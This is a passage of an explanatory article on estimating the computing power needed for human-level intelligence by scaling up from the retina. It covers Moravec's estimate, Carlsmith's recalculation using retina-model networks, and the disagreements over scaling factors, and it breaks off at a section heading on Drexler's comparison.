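# Estimating the computing power needed for general intelligence from animal senses

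## What is being estimated, and how a sense organ comes into it

Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to estimate how fast a computer must be to match a human mind. They cannot calculate this directly from the brain, because nobody knows what most of its circuits compute, so several researchers started from the eye. Engineers have written programs that find edges in an image, follow a moving object or name what a photograph shows, and they can count the operations such a program uses. If a piece of an animal's visual system does roughly the same job, the count gives an estimate of the computing power of that piece, which researchers can scale up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate of this kind, from the human retina.

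These estimates are of the computing power needed to match a mind with general intelligence, meaning the ability to perform, or learn to perform, roughly all the cognitive tasks that humans can. Much of the difficulty in making them arises because this ability is far broader than seeing.

Researchers use the eye mostly for practical reasons. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed the full range of these estimates for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He chose the retina because neuroscientists know broadly what it does and can measure and control the light going in and the signals coming out. They can do neither for most circuits deeper in the brain. Vision is also a large part of what a primate brain does. *Why Is There So Much More Research on Vision* reports that it takes up 54% of the neocortex, the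 brain's folded outer layer, in macaque monkeys, compared with 3% for hearing alone and 11% for touch and body sense.

### Operations, instructions and bits

Most recent estimates count floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, and FLOP/s is how many a machine performs per second. A graphics processor that sold for about $10,000 in 2020 could reach 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could reach about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

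Moravec measured computing power in an older unit, MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction may be an addition, but it may also fetch a number from memory or jump to another line of the program, so there is no fixed rate for converting MIPS into FLOP/s.

A FLOP/s figure measures only processing speed, but a computer also needs memory and bandwidth between its processors. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) concludes that simulations of a mammal's brain today run short of both before they run short of processing power.

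It also leaves out training compute, the total number of operations needed to produce the system by machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself over many examples. Running compute is the number of operations per second needed to operate the finished system. ResNet-152, an image classifier that Carlsmith uses as an illustration, takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. At ten pictures a second, its running compute would be 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Estimates based on an eye or a brain are of running compute. Deriving training compute from them requires further assumptions, which the "biological anchors" forecast proposes.

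The information a sense organ delivers is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and an information rate is a number of bits per second. Bits per second and FLOP/s measure different things. A camera can output far more bits per second than a chess program takes in, while doing far less arithmetic.

### From the eye to the cortex

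Photoreceptors in the retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, turn light into electrical signals. Kolb's *Facts and Figures concerning the human retina* lists 6.4 million cones, the photoreceptors for colour and daylight vision, and 110 to 125 million rods, which work in dim light. The signals pass through a middle layer of cells to the ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons. Each ganglion cell sends spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, down a long fibre, and the fibres from one eye make up its optic nerve. The counts Kolb lists run from about 565,000 to 1.2 million fibres per nerve, and most authors round to a million.

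That makes an average of more than a hundred photoreceptors for every ganglion cell, but the ratio varies across the retina. The fovea, the small pit used for looking directly at something, has two ganglion cells for each cone, so the pooling of many photoreceptors into one ganglion cell happens away from the centre of gaze. The retina also processes the image rather than just shrinking it, since a typical mammal has about 20 types of ganglion cell that encode the image in different ways.

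The two optic nerves meet behind the eyes, where the fibres from the nose side of each retina cross to the opposite half of the brain. Most visual signals then pass through a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. From there they spread to other visual areas.

The information rate falls steeply along this path, though published figures disagree about how steeply. *The restless brain* gives roughly 10¹⁰ bits per second arriving at the retina, 10⁶ leaving it and 10⁴ reaching the layer of V1 that receives the input. The middle figure is one bit per second for each of the optic nerve's million or so fibres, which looks low. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reviews measurements in which guinea pig ganglion cells carried about 13 or 21 bits per second, depending on the type of cell. At those rates, a million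 human fibres would carry 13 to 21 million bits per second, close to the 20 million that Carlsmith quotes from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar. The rate also depends on the stimulus, and rabbit cells responding to flashed spots carried only two or three bits per second. Even at the guinea pig rates, the optic nerve would carry only about one or two thousandths of the information arriving at the retina.

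### Scaling up from a part to the whole

The functional method takes the cost of a program that does the job of one part of the brain and scales it up. As a formula:

**brain compute = (C × k) ÷ (t × f)**

- C is the running compute of the artificial equivalent.
- k corrects for its shortfall. If the program does the job less well than the animal, k is the factor by which its cost would have to rise to close the gap.
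- t is the task share, the fraction of the brain region's activity that serves the task.
- f is the region's fraction of the whole brain. Its inverse, 1/f, is the scaling factor.

Carlsmith goes through these steps for the visual cortex in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of his longer study.

For example, suppose a program that tells voices apart uses 10⁹ FLOP/s, and its makers guess that matching a human listener would take ten times as much, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Suppose also that the brain region responsible for this task holds 1% of the brain's neurons, and that a tenth of the region's activity goes to telling voices apart. Then a thousandth of the brain is doing work equivalent to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹³ FLOP/s.

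In this example, C is measured, but the other three numbers are guesses. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Even f, which seems purely anatomical, depends on what one measures. According to *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, V1 makes up about 1.5% of human grey matter by volume, which gives a scaling factor of about 67. Using the number of neurons, the number of synapses (the junctions between neurons), mass or energy use instead can give a different factor, and there is no accepted theory of which measure tracks computation. Whichever measure one uses, the method works only if the rest of the brain needs about as much computation per unit as the part one started from, which is a large assumption when comparing, say, an eye with a frontal lobe.

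The mechanistic method avoids that assumption by estimating the computing power needed to model the brain's own mechanisms. Carlsmith starts from about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. He assumes each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike's effect at a synapse gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The same range allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing when it fires. He argues that learning probably fits within the range too, and that other signalling in the brain, such as slow chemical signalling, adds comparatively little.

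The mechanistic method's weak point is uncertainty about how much biological detail a model must include. Carlsmith cites 2008 estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model of neural populations to 10⁴³ for one that tracks single molecules. Work on small animals has not settled the question. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but Zanichelli and colleagues still report only models that reproduce particular behaviours of the worm. The functional method avoids the question because a program that does the same task already omits any biological detail the task doesn't require. This is its main advantage and a reason to use it to check the mechanistic range, even though Carlsmith gives it less weight.

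### Enough is not the same as necessary

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough for a machine to match the brain at its tasks, given suitable software. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be required. Later users of the number have not always kept these qualifications.

He explains the point with a bridge. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge, and knows of only one, can count its bricks. If there are 100,000, then 100,000 are enough, but the count doesn't show whether a better design would stand with 20,000. The brain is the one known example of a system with general intelligence, and evolution built it from slow, unreliable cells, inside a skull, with limited energy and no chance to start again from scratch. An engineer faces few of those constraints. The functional method is also imprecise because C is the computing power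 used by whatever program happens to exist. When somebody writes a more efficient program, the estimate for the brain falls even though the brain hasn't changed.

A sound estimate supports, at most, the claim that a certain amount of computing power would be enough for general intelligence, given suitable software. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s without a suitable program is no closer to general intelligence than a slower one, and finding that program may be harder than getting the computing power.

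*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, shows how an estimate of sufficient computing power can become a minimum. It assumes that the hardest tasks to automate need about as much computation as a human brain, and starts from Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It raises this by one to two powers of ten, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient, and uses the result, 10²⁴ FLOP per year or about 3×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, as a minimum, allowing a hundredfold error on either side. Carlsmith offered his figure as probably sufficient, so using it to set a minimum needs a separate argument. One possible argument comes from Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, who suggested to Carlsmith that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, the brain's computing power would also be evidence about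 the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea.

### Three claims about senses and intelligence

It is easy to slide between three different claims here, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

One approach uses a sense organ's processing to calibrate an estimate of the brain's computing power. It treats the organ as a sample of nervous tissue whose computing requirements are known. A blurry eye would work as well as a sharp one, as long as researchers know what it computes and how its tissue compares with the rest of the brain.

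Another is that animals with sharper senses need more compute. Doubling an image's resolution in both directions gives it four times as many pixels, so a program that applies the same filter at every pixel does four times the work. But that extra work falls on the early stages of vision. Once an animal has recognised a fox, deciding what to do about it doesn't have to take more compute just because the image was sharper.

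The boldest claim is that more sensory input yields more intelligence. Counting bits cannot establish this, because the count doesn't measure what the bits represent. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, a study of insect eyes, notes that its own measure, Claude Shannon's standard definition of information rate, treats all parts of a signal alike, whatever they represent. For example, a screen of random static carries more bits than a page of print, but a viewer can learn nothing from it.

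A person can accept the calibration claim and reject the other two. Even if animals with sharp eyesight were no more intelligent than animals with poor eyesight, the retina might still be a fair guide to how much computing power it takes to imitate neural tissue. And if intelligence rose with sensory input, that would not show that imitating a neuron in the eye takes as much computing power as imitating one in the frontal lobe.

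### Turing's guess

Alan Turing had already wondered how the brain divides its resources between seeing and thinking. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing also asked what a machine would need to play the game well. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity at the time ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing leaned towards the low end and believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of this capacity. "Most of it is probably used for the retention of visual impressions," he wrote. He would be surprised if the game took more than 10⁹ bits, about half the contents of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by his reckoning, "at any rate against a blind man". He did not explain this qualification, but presumably a blind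 interrogator would be less likely to test the machine on how things look.

This was a guess about storage. Turing thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough already, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and that the main problem was programming. He offered no evidence for the visual share either. Later anatomy gives a rough check. *Connectivity reveals homology between the visual systems* puts vision at 20–30% of the human cortex and about 50% of the macaque's. The human share is large but well short of most of the cortex, and cortical area doesn't measure memory. If Turing was even roughly right, a whole-brain figure overstates what a machine needs for conversation alone, because a good part of the total is used for sight.

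## The human retina: Moravec's estimate and its recalculation

In the early 1970s, many artificial intelligence researchers still shared Turing's view that computing speed was not the main obstacle. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, wrote that existing machines were adequate and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. His student Hans Moravec came to disagree through his work on computer vision. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision, in which a program judges distance by comparing two pictures of a scene, so a computer that could do the work of a whole nervous system had to be even further off.

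To estimate how much further, Moravec first compared the number of switching operations in the brain with the number in computer circuits. He got about a trillion operations per second, a million times what his colleagues' computers could do. But counting switching operations doesn't show how much useful work they do. In the mid-1980s, for his book *Mind Children* (1988), he based a new estimate on a piece of nervous tissue whose function he could already partly program.

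### A million detectors, ten times a second

Each of the retina's million or so ganglion cells reports on one small patch of the image. A typical one responds to the difference between the light in the middle of its patch and the light around it. Under even lighting the two cancel out, but where the border of an object crosses the patch they usually don't, so the cell works as an edge detector. Ganglion cells also respond to changes over time, which can signal motion. Robot vision programs did both jobs, and Moravec used their cost to estimate the computing power of the retina. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives this version of the calculation:

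- The retina makes a million edge or motion detections for each image, one per ganglion cell.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so an image takes 100 million instructions.
- The retina processes about ten images per second, which makes 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it needs 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

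The 100 instructions came from Moravec's experience with robot vision, and the 1998 paper doesn't itemise them. A detection could plausibly take about that many. For example, a program that compares the middle of a 7-by-7-pixel patch with its rim might fetch 49 brightness values from memory and add or subtract each one, which takes 98 instructions. Carlsmith reports that the computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter expected Moravec's robot vision figures to be accurate. But Moravec's figures are not consistent. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) allows "a few hundred" instructions for each of ten million detections per second, which should come to several thousand MIPS, but he gives the total as "over 1,000".

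The rate of ten images per second is also approximate. People stop seeing separate frames at about that rate, but Moravec acknowledged that they can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. Using the higher rate would multiply the estimate by five.

### From the retina to the brain

In the 1980s, Moravec scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain by number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations per second. That is 10,000 times his figure for the retina, although the neuron counts in his 1998 paper (100 billion in the brain and 100 million in the retina) differ by a factor of only 1,000. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose to 100 trillion.

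Moravec's ratio of brain volume to retina volume is also imprecise. The 1998 paper describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full centimetre square, its volume would be 50 cubic millimetres, and Moravec's 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain would be 30,000 times as large. His ratio of 100,000 requires a retina of 15 cubic millimetres.

Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. It can't fairly be compared with the computing power needed for a model that reproduces the activity of each neuron, because that is a harder task.

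The same conversion gives 100 MIPS for a housefly with 100,000 neurons, about the power of the computer in Navlab, an experimental self-driving vehicle. It gives about 50,000 MIPS for a gram of rat brain. These figures are very rough. Moravec equated insect brainpower with 1 MIPS in his summary of a chapter of his next book, *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), but called 10 MIPS "insectlike" in his 2000 article. In that article he also gave a mouse 100,000 MIPS, twice the figure for the gram of rat brain, though a mouse's brain is smaller than a rat's. The animal figures can't confirm the human one, because Moravec derived them from the same retina calculation.

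### Deep Blue and the hardware forecast

Moravec checked his estimate against computer chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second on 256 special-purpose chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match that rate. This is about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so he concluded that the computer and Kasparov being closely matched supported the estimate.

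The chess comparison is weak support, because nobody has measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. Moravec's earlier estimate of 10 million MIPS for the brain would imply an efficiency of about a third, and an estimate of a billion MIPS would imply one in 300. Neither efficiency is obviously wrong. Deep Blue also played differently from a person, searching an average of fourteen half-moves ahead as fast as possible, so equal strength at chess doesn't imply equal computing power.

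Moravec used the estimate to forecast when humanlike robots would become affordable. According to a review of *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books, he expected robots to reach "human equivalence" in about forty years. By 1998 the fastest supercomputers could do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to spend so much on imitating one person when millions of people were available. He was waiting for 100 million MIPS to cost about $1,000. The computing power available at a given price was then doubling every year, and he expected suitable machines in the 2020s. His hardware forecast was close. A $10,000 graphics processor could reach 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2020, which matches his figure at ten times his price if an instruction counts as roughly one FLOP.

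In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned whether computing speed was what held AI back. Moravec had argued that AI progresses as fast as its researchers get faster computers, citing chess, vision and speech recognition. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they expected computing speed to be the limit there, and had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got vastly more computing power, but he thought that under the conditions of the time computing power determined how fast AI progressed.

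### Volume or neuron count?

In the same commentary, Anders Sandberg questioned the step from retina to brain. He pointed out that the retina is a flat, highly optimised sheet of fairly uniform circuits, while the cortex appears to be a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power. He thought these differences ruled out comparing volumes, so he compared neuron counts instead. He used 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons for the brain and 10⁸ for the retina, which gave a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000.

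Sandberg concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be 10 to 100 times too small. But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by Sandberg's own ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure 10 to 100 times too large. Carlsmith also thinks Sandberg's upper count of neurons is too high, which would put the ratio near 1,000.

A separate calculation by Sandberg gives 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. He grouped the neurons of the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of around 100 neurons each and assumed that each column connects to about 1% of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. He then assumed 100 spikes per second on each link and one instruction per spike. But this is a mechanistic estimate, and it doesn't help decide how to scale up from a retina.

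Moravec used an argument about evolution to defend his use of volume. Two small neurons need about as much energy and material as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximize computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of neurons. One neuron with ten thousand synapses might do as much computation as 50 neurons with 50 synapses each, which a neuron count would not reflect. He also objected to counting spikes, because the same number of switching events can produce very different amounts of useful computation.

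Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical tissue, but thought this could make his figure for the brain either too high or too low. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average nervous tissue, which would make the figure too high. But evolution had more freedom in designing tissue that light doesn't have to pass through, and may have found better solutions there, which would make the figure too low.

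Much of the brain's volume is fibres connecting distant regions, and a small sheet like the retina needs far less of this wiring, so volume may overstate how much more computation the brain does. Neuron count probably understates the difference, because it counts a cortical neuron with thousands of inputs the same as a small cell in the retina. Moravec's argument is a reason to expect evolution to use volume efficiently throughout the nervous system, but different tissues could still do different amounts of computation per cubic millimetre.

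### What else the retina does

Both men were scaling up an estimate that covered only part of the retina's work. Carlsmith lists several things the retina does besides detecting edges and motion:

- It anticipates motion. Turning light into a nerve signal takes time, so activity in the retina should lag behind the image of a moving object, but the retina can compensate for the delay.
- It signals the absence of something predictable. Ganglion cells fall into step with a regular series of flashes, and some respond when a flash fails to come.
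- It adapts to the light level, which varies by a factor of about a billion over a day. A spiking neuron's own range covers a factor of only about 100.
- It helps to suppress vision during saccades, the quick jumps of the eye in which the image sweeps across the retina too fast to be useful.

*The Standard Model of the Retina* (2025) also describes ganglion cells that stay silent when the whole scene moves at once, as it does whenever the eyes move. It reports such computations across about 40 types of ganglion cell. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020), humans have about 20 types and mice perhaps 40. Chichilnisky, a Stanford neuroscientist working on an artificial retina, added that the types do very different things and some may be simpler than others.

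Estimating the computing power needed for each of these functions separately would take a program for each, and researchers may not have found them all. An alternative is to train a neural network to predict when the ganglion cells will fire. Almost everything the retina sends to the brain travels as ganglion-cell spikes, so a network that predicted them correctly under all conditions would cover every function, including unknown ones.

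### The cost of predicting spikes

Carlsmith based his recalculation on two such networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at many positions in an image. They trained it on recordings of salamander ganglion cells responding to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the cells' activity at more than 0.7. The benchmark is about 0.8, which measures how consistently the retina responds when the same scene is repeated.

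Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020) lists how much computation each layer of the network needs. Baccus, a Stanford neurobiologist, helped develop the network. It takes in the last 40 frames of a film, each 50 by 50 pixels and lasting 10 milliseconds.

- The first layer has eight filters, each covering 15 by 15 pixels over all 40 frames. Applying one filter at one position takes 9,000 multiplications and 9,000 additions. With 36 by 36 positions and eight filters, the layer needs 187 million FLOP.
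- The second layer applies eight more filters to the results, at 26 by 26 positions, and needs 10.5 million FLOP.
- The third layer combines these results into a prediction for one ganglion cell and needs 10,816 FLOP.

The total is 197 million FLOP for every 10-millisecond step, or about 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The first layer accounts for 95% of it.

Only the third layer is specific to a particular cell. Predicting one more cell from the same images therefore adds only about a million FLOP/s, and the cost per cell falls steeply as more cells share the network:

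| Cells sharing the network | Total cost (FLOP/s) | Cost per cell (FLOP/s) | Cost for a million cells (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0×10¹⁰ | 2×10¹⁰ | 2×10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 2.0×10¹⁰ | 2×10⁹ | 2×10¹⁵ |
| 676 | 2.04×10¹⁰ | 3×10⁷ | 3×10¹³ |
| 2,500 | 2.24×10¹⁰ | 9×10⁶ | 9×10¹² |

A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells. Baccus could easily imagine scaling up to 676 cells, the number of positions in the second layer, or to 2,500, the number of pixels in the input. Carlsmith used 2,500, which gives about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell and 10¹³ FLOP/s for a whole retina. He wrote that he had no clear idea how to choose the number, and the choice changes the estimate by a factor of about 2,000.

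The size of the images suggests that 2,500 ganglion cells is reasonable for an average patch of human retina. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec, 2025), which reused the data from these recordings, reports that each pixel covered 50 micrometres of retina, so the whole image was 2.5 millimetres across. It would take 400 such patches to cover a human retina of 2,500 square millimetres, the area that Carlsmith quotes from Rahul Sarpeshkar, and a million ganglion cells divided among them come to 2,500 each. But these pixels are too coarse for human vision, because the 400 patches would have a million pixels in total, while the human eye has about six million cones. A network with enough detail for a human eye would need a larger input, and its first layer would need more computation.

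Carlsmith's other source, Batty and colleagues (2017), modelled primate cells with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. The network captured around 80% of the explainable variance. Carlsmith estimates that it needs about 10⁵ FLOP for each step of 0.83 milliseconds, or about 10⁸ FLOP/s. He wasn't sure how the computation would grow with the number of cells, so he assumed one network per cell, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina. This is probably too high, because Batty and colleagues designed the network for several cells to share.

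Neither network models the retina completely. Both work on small black-and-white images from a narrow range of scenes and leave out adaptation to changing light. Including adaptation may not add much computation. Meister, a Caltech neuroscientist, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019) that a model with three variables gets light adaptation about 80% right.

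Other gaps are harder to quantify. Ganglion cells fire in partly coordinated patterns that may carry information, and Baccus's laboratory had not yet tested whether its network reproduced them. A model can also make an important mistake and still have a high correlation. Baccus gave the example of missing a tiger hiding in the bushes, which might lower the correlation only slightly. Researchers also don't know how many recordings would be enough. Chichilnisky's laboratory had recorded about 500,000 ganglion cells and 50 billion spikes, and he thought even that might be too few.

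### Why the estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 or more

Moravec allows 1,000 instructions per second for each ganglion cell. Carlsmith's two figures are 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, four to five orders of magnitude more.

Part of the gap comes from different update rates. Moravec's detectors work ten times a second, while the convolutional network makes 100 predictions a second and the recurrent network makes about 1,200. Most of the gap, however, comes from the work done at each update. Moravec allowed 100 instructions, while the convolutional network needs about 90,000 FLOP per cell, even when 2,500 cells share it, and the recurrent network needs about 100,000.

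These differences arise largely because the tasks differ. An edge detector has to signal an edge in its patch, whereas a model of a spike train has to predict how strongly one particular cell will fire in the next hundredth of a second. The model therefore has to capture even quirks of that cell that don't affect what the animal sees. Chichilnisky pointed out that researchers often don't know whether a given error in a model matters, or whether a person would even notice it.

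The functions that Moravec left out must account for some of the gap, but Carlsmith would be somewhat surprised if they multiplied the computation required by 10,000 or more. He thinks the networks plausibly use more computation than the retina's functions require, possibly much more. Their size reflects design choices that nobody has shown to be necessary, and image classifiers that take in far larger colour pictures run on a similar number of FLOP/s. The convolutional network also reprocesses all 40 frames every 10 milliseconds. A program that kept a running record of recent input could avoid much of that work.

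Sarpeshkar's estimate falls between those of the two approaches, though much closer to Moravec's. He assumes at least one multiplication per synapse, 12 times a second. With about a billion synapses in the retina, that comes to roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that Sarpeshkar gives little justification for these assumptions.

### Retina models of 2025 and 2026

Newer work shows that the retina's known functions can take little computing power. *Programmable Silicon Retina on Pixel Processor Array* (Lewandowski, Marcireau and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that detects edges and motion, adjusts its sensitivity to local contrast and produces spikes. On a laptop graphics processor, the model handled more than 30,000 frames of 256 by 256 pixels per second, or about 2 billion pixel updates per second, not counting the time to move data on and off the chip. At Moravec's ten images a second,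 a retina with a million points needs 10 million updates per second, or 0.5% of that capacity. At 100 images a second, it would need 5%.

For each pixel, the model computes three blurs, five filters over time, a contrast adjustment and two simulated neurons. If the blurs are narrow, this takes something like 100 operations, close to Moravec's allowance, though the model does more than his two kinds of detection. Lewandowski and colleagues also ran a simplified version on an experimental chip that does its arithmetic inside the image sensor. At 128 by 128 pixels, it worked reasonably well at 100 to 200 frames per second in ordinary indoor light, using less than a watt. They tested the model on computer vision tasks, such as predicting where people look in a video, but not on how well it predicts the spikes of a living retina.

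Predicting those spikes still seems to take larger models. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, calls deep neural networks the most successful models so far and concludes that moving natural scenes seem to require at least three layers. Dobek and colleagues tried to make such models smaller. They compared a version of the Maheswaranathan network with two kinds of recurrent network that had about a fifth to an eighth as many parameters, the numbers that a network learns. On a large set of images, the smaller networks took 5 microseconds per prediction and the larger one took 23, but on a smaller set all the models took about the same time.

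The smaller networks were also worse at timing the bursts of firing. For a recording of nine cells, the better of the two reached a correlation of 0.48, against 0.57 for the convolutional network. For a recording of 14 cells, the correlations were closer, at 0.57 and 0.59. Even if the smaller networks' speed advantage meant that they used four or five times fewer FLOP, this would only reduce the gap from a factor of 10,000 to one of 2,000 to 2,500.

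Other recent models improve accuracy or training efficiency rather than the compute needed to run them. In *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina*, Azeglio (2025) reached correlations of up to 0.75, compared with a retinal reliability of 0.80, using half the usual training data and no extra layers. Training already takes little compute by the standards of modern AI. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) reports training a model of a mouse retina in less than 20 minutes on a graphics processor, and a model of a marmoset retina in less than 16 hours.

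Models still predict some cells much better than others. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), a model's predictions for 36 cells had a median correlation of 0.42 with the recordings, or 0.60 after a correction for noise. The best-predicted cell reached 0.89 after the correction. This unevenness makes it hard to estimate how much computing power an accurate model of every cell would need. Better designs could reduce the amount, but the cells that today's models predict badly might need larger models.

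### Scaling the new figures to the whole brain

Carlsmith scaled up Moravec's figure and the two newer ones by five measures of how much larger the brain is than the retina:

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec (10⁹ per second) | From the convolutional network (10¹³ FLOP/s) | From the recurrent network (10¹⁴ FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4×10³ to 10⁵ | 4×10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4×10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4×10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
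| Volume | 4×10³ to 10⁵ | 4×10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4×10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4×10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4×10³ | 4×10¹² | 4×10¹⁶ | 4×10¹⁷ |

The results range from 10¹² to 10²⁰, a span of eight orders of magnitude. Five of these come from the estimate for the retina itself and three from the choice of scaling factor, which is what Moravec and Sandberg disagreed about.

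Some of the scaling factors are based on poor measurements. Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams, which is why the ratios for mass range so widely. The synapse ratio depends on Sarpeshkar's count of a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith could not tell where that number came from.

Moravec's figure, scaled up, gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵, which overlaps the lower half of Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The neural networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, which is mostly above that range. Carlsmith treats the network figures as only weak evidence that the brain might need more than his range allows. He is very unsure how the networks would scale to a whole retina, and wary of relying on a few studies he hasn't investigated in depth. He also thinks the networks may be doing more computation than the retina's job requires.

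Scientists who study the retina were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from it to the whole brain. Meister did not consider the retina especially simple, since it probably has around a hundred cell types and very intricate circuits. He was open to using this method to set an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating a brain. He expected AI systems with human abilities to need less computing power, because they would use methods better suited to silicon. Baccus said "maybe", though he thought a comparison by volume might work.

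Baccus also described two reasons the cortex could need more computation. A cortical neuron can have tens of thousands of inputs, far more than a retinal neuron. Scaling by synapses partly accounts for this, but scaling by neurons doesn't. He thought feedback might be the trickiest difference. Signals in the retina flow almost entirely in one direction, from the photoreceptors to the optic nerve, whereas regions of the cortex constantly send signals back to one another. Feedback could make the exact timing of spikes important, perhaps to within a millisecond, and a model that averages over 10 milliseconds would then be too coarse. Running his network in 1-millisecond steps would require ten times as many predictions per second. Even so, Baccus did not expect to need a detailed simulation of each neuron's biology.

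The retina is also specialised for one set of tasks and changes little with experience. It adapts to light and to the statistics of its surroundings, but Meister said researchers had looked for more sophisticated learning, such as storing images, and found none. Chichilnisky thought the brain was probably much more plastic, meaning that experience changes its circuits more. He considered this a difference of degree, since plasticity takes resources and not every circuit would benefit from it. Baccus noted that the known rules by which synapses change are simple to program. If they account for most of what the brain learns, learning may add only modestly to the computing power needed. If they don't, the retina is little help in estimating what the rest requires, because it learns so little itself.

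## The visual cortex and image classifiers

The retina estimates leave open whether cortex, with its feedback and learning, needs more computing power per cubic millimetre than retina does. A second version of the functional method compares part of the visual cortex with an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a label such as "beagle" or "teapot" to a photograph. Engineers can count a classifier's operations exactly, but it is hard to decide how much of the visual cortex does the same job, because no region is devoted solely to labelling pictures.

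Most of these comparisons use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its standard test has 1,000 categories, and a network's top-five accuracy is the percentage of photographs whose correct label is among the network's five top-ranked labels.

### Drexler's comparison

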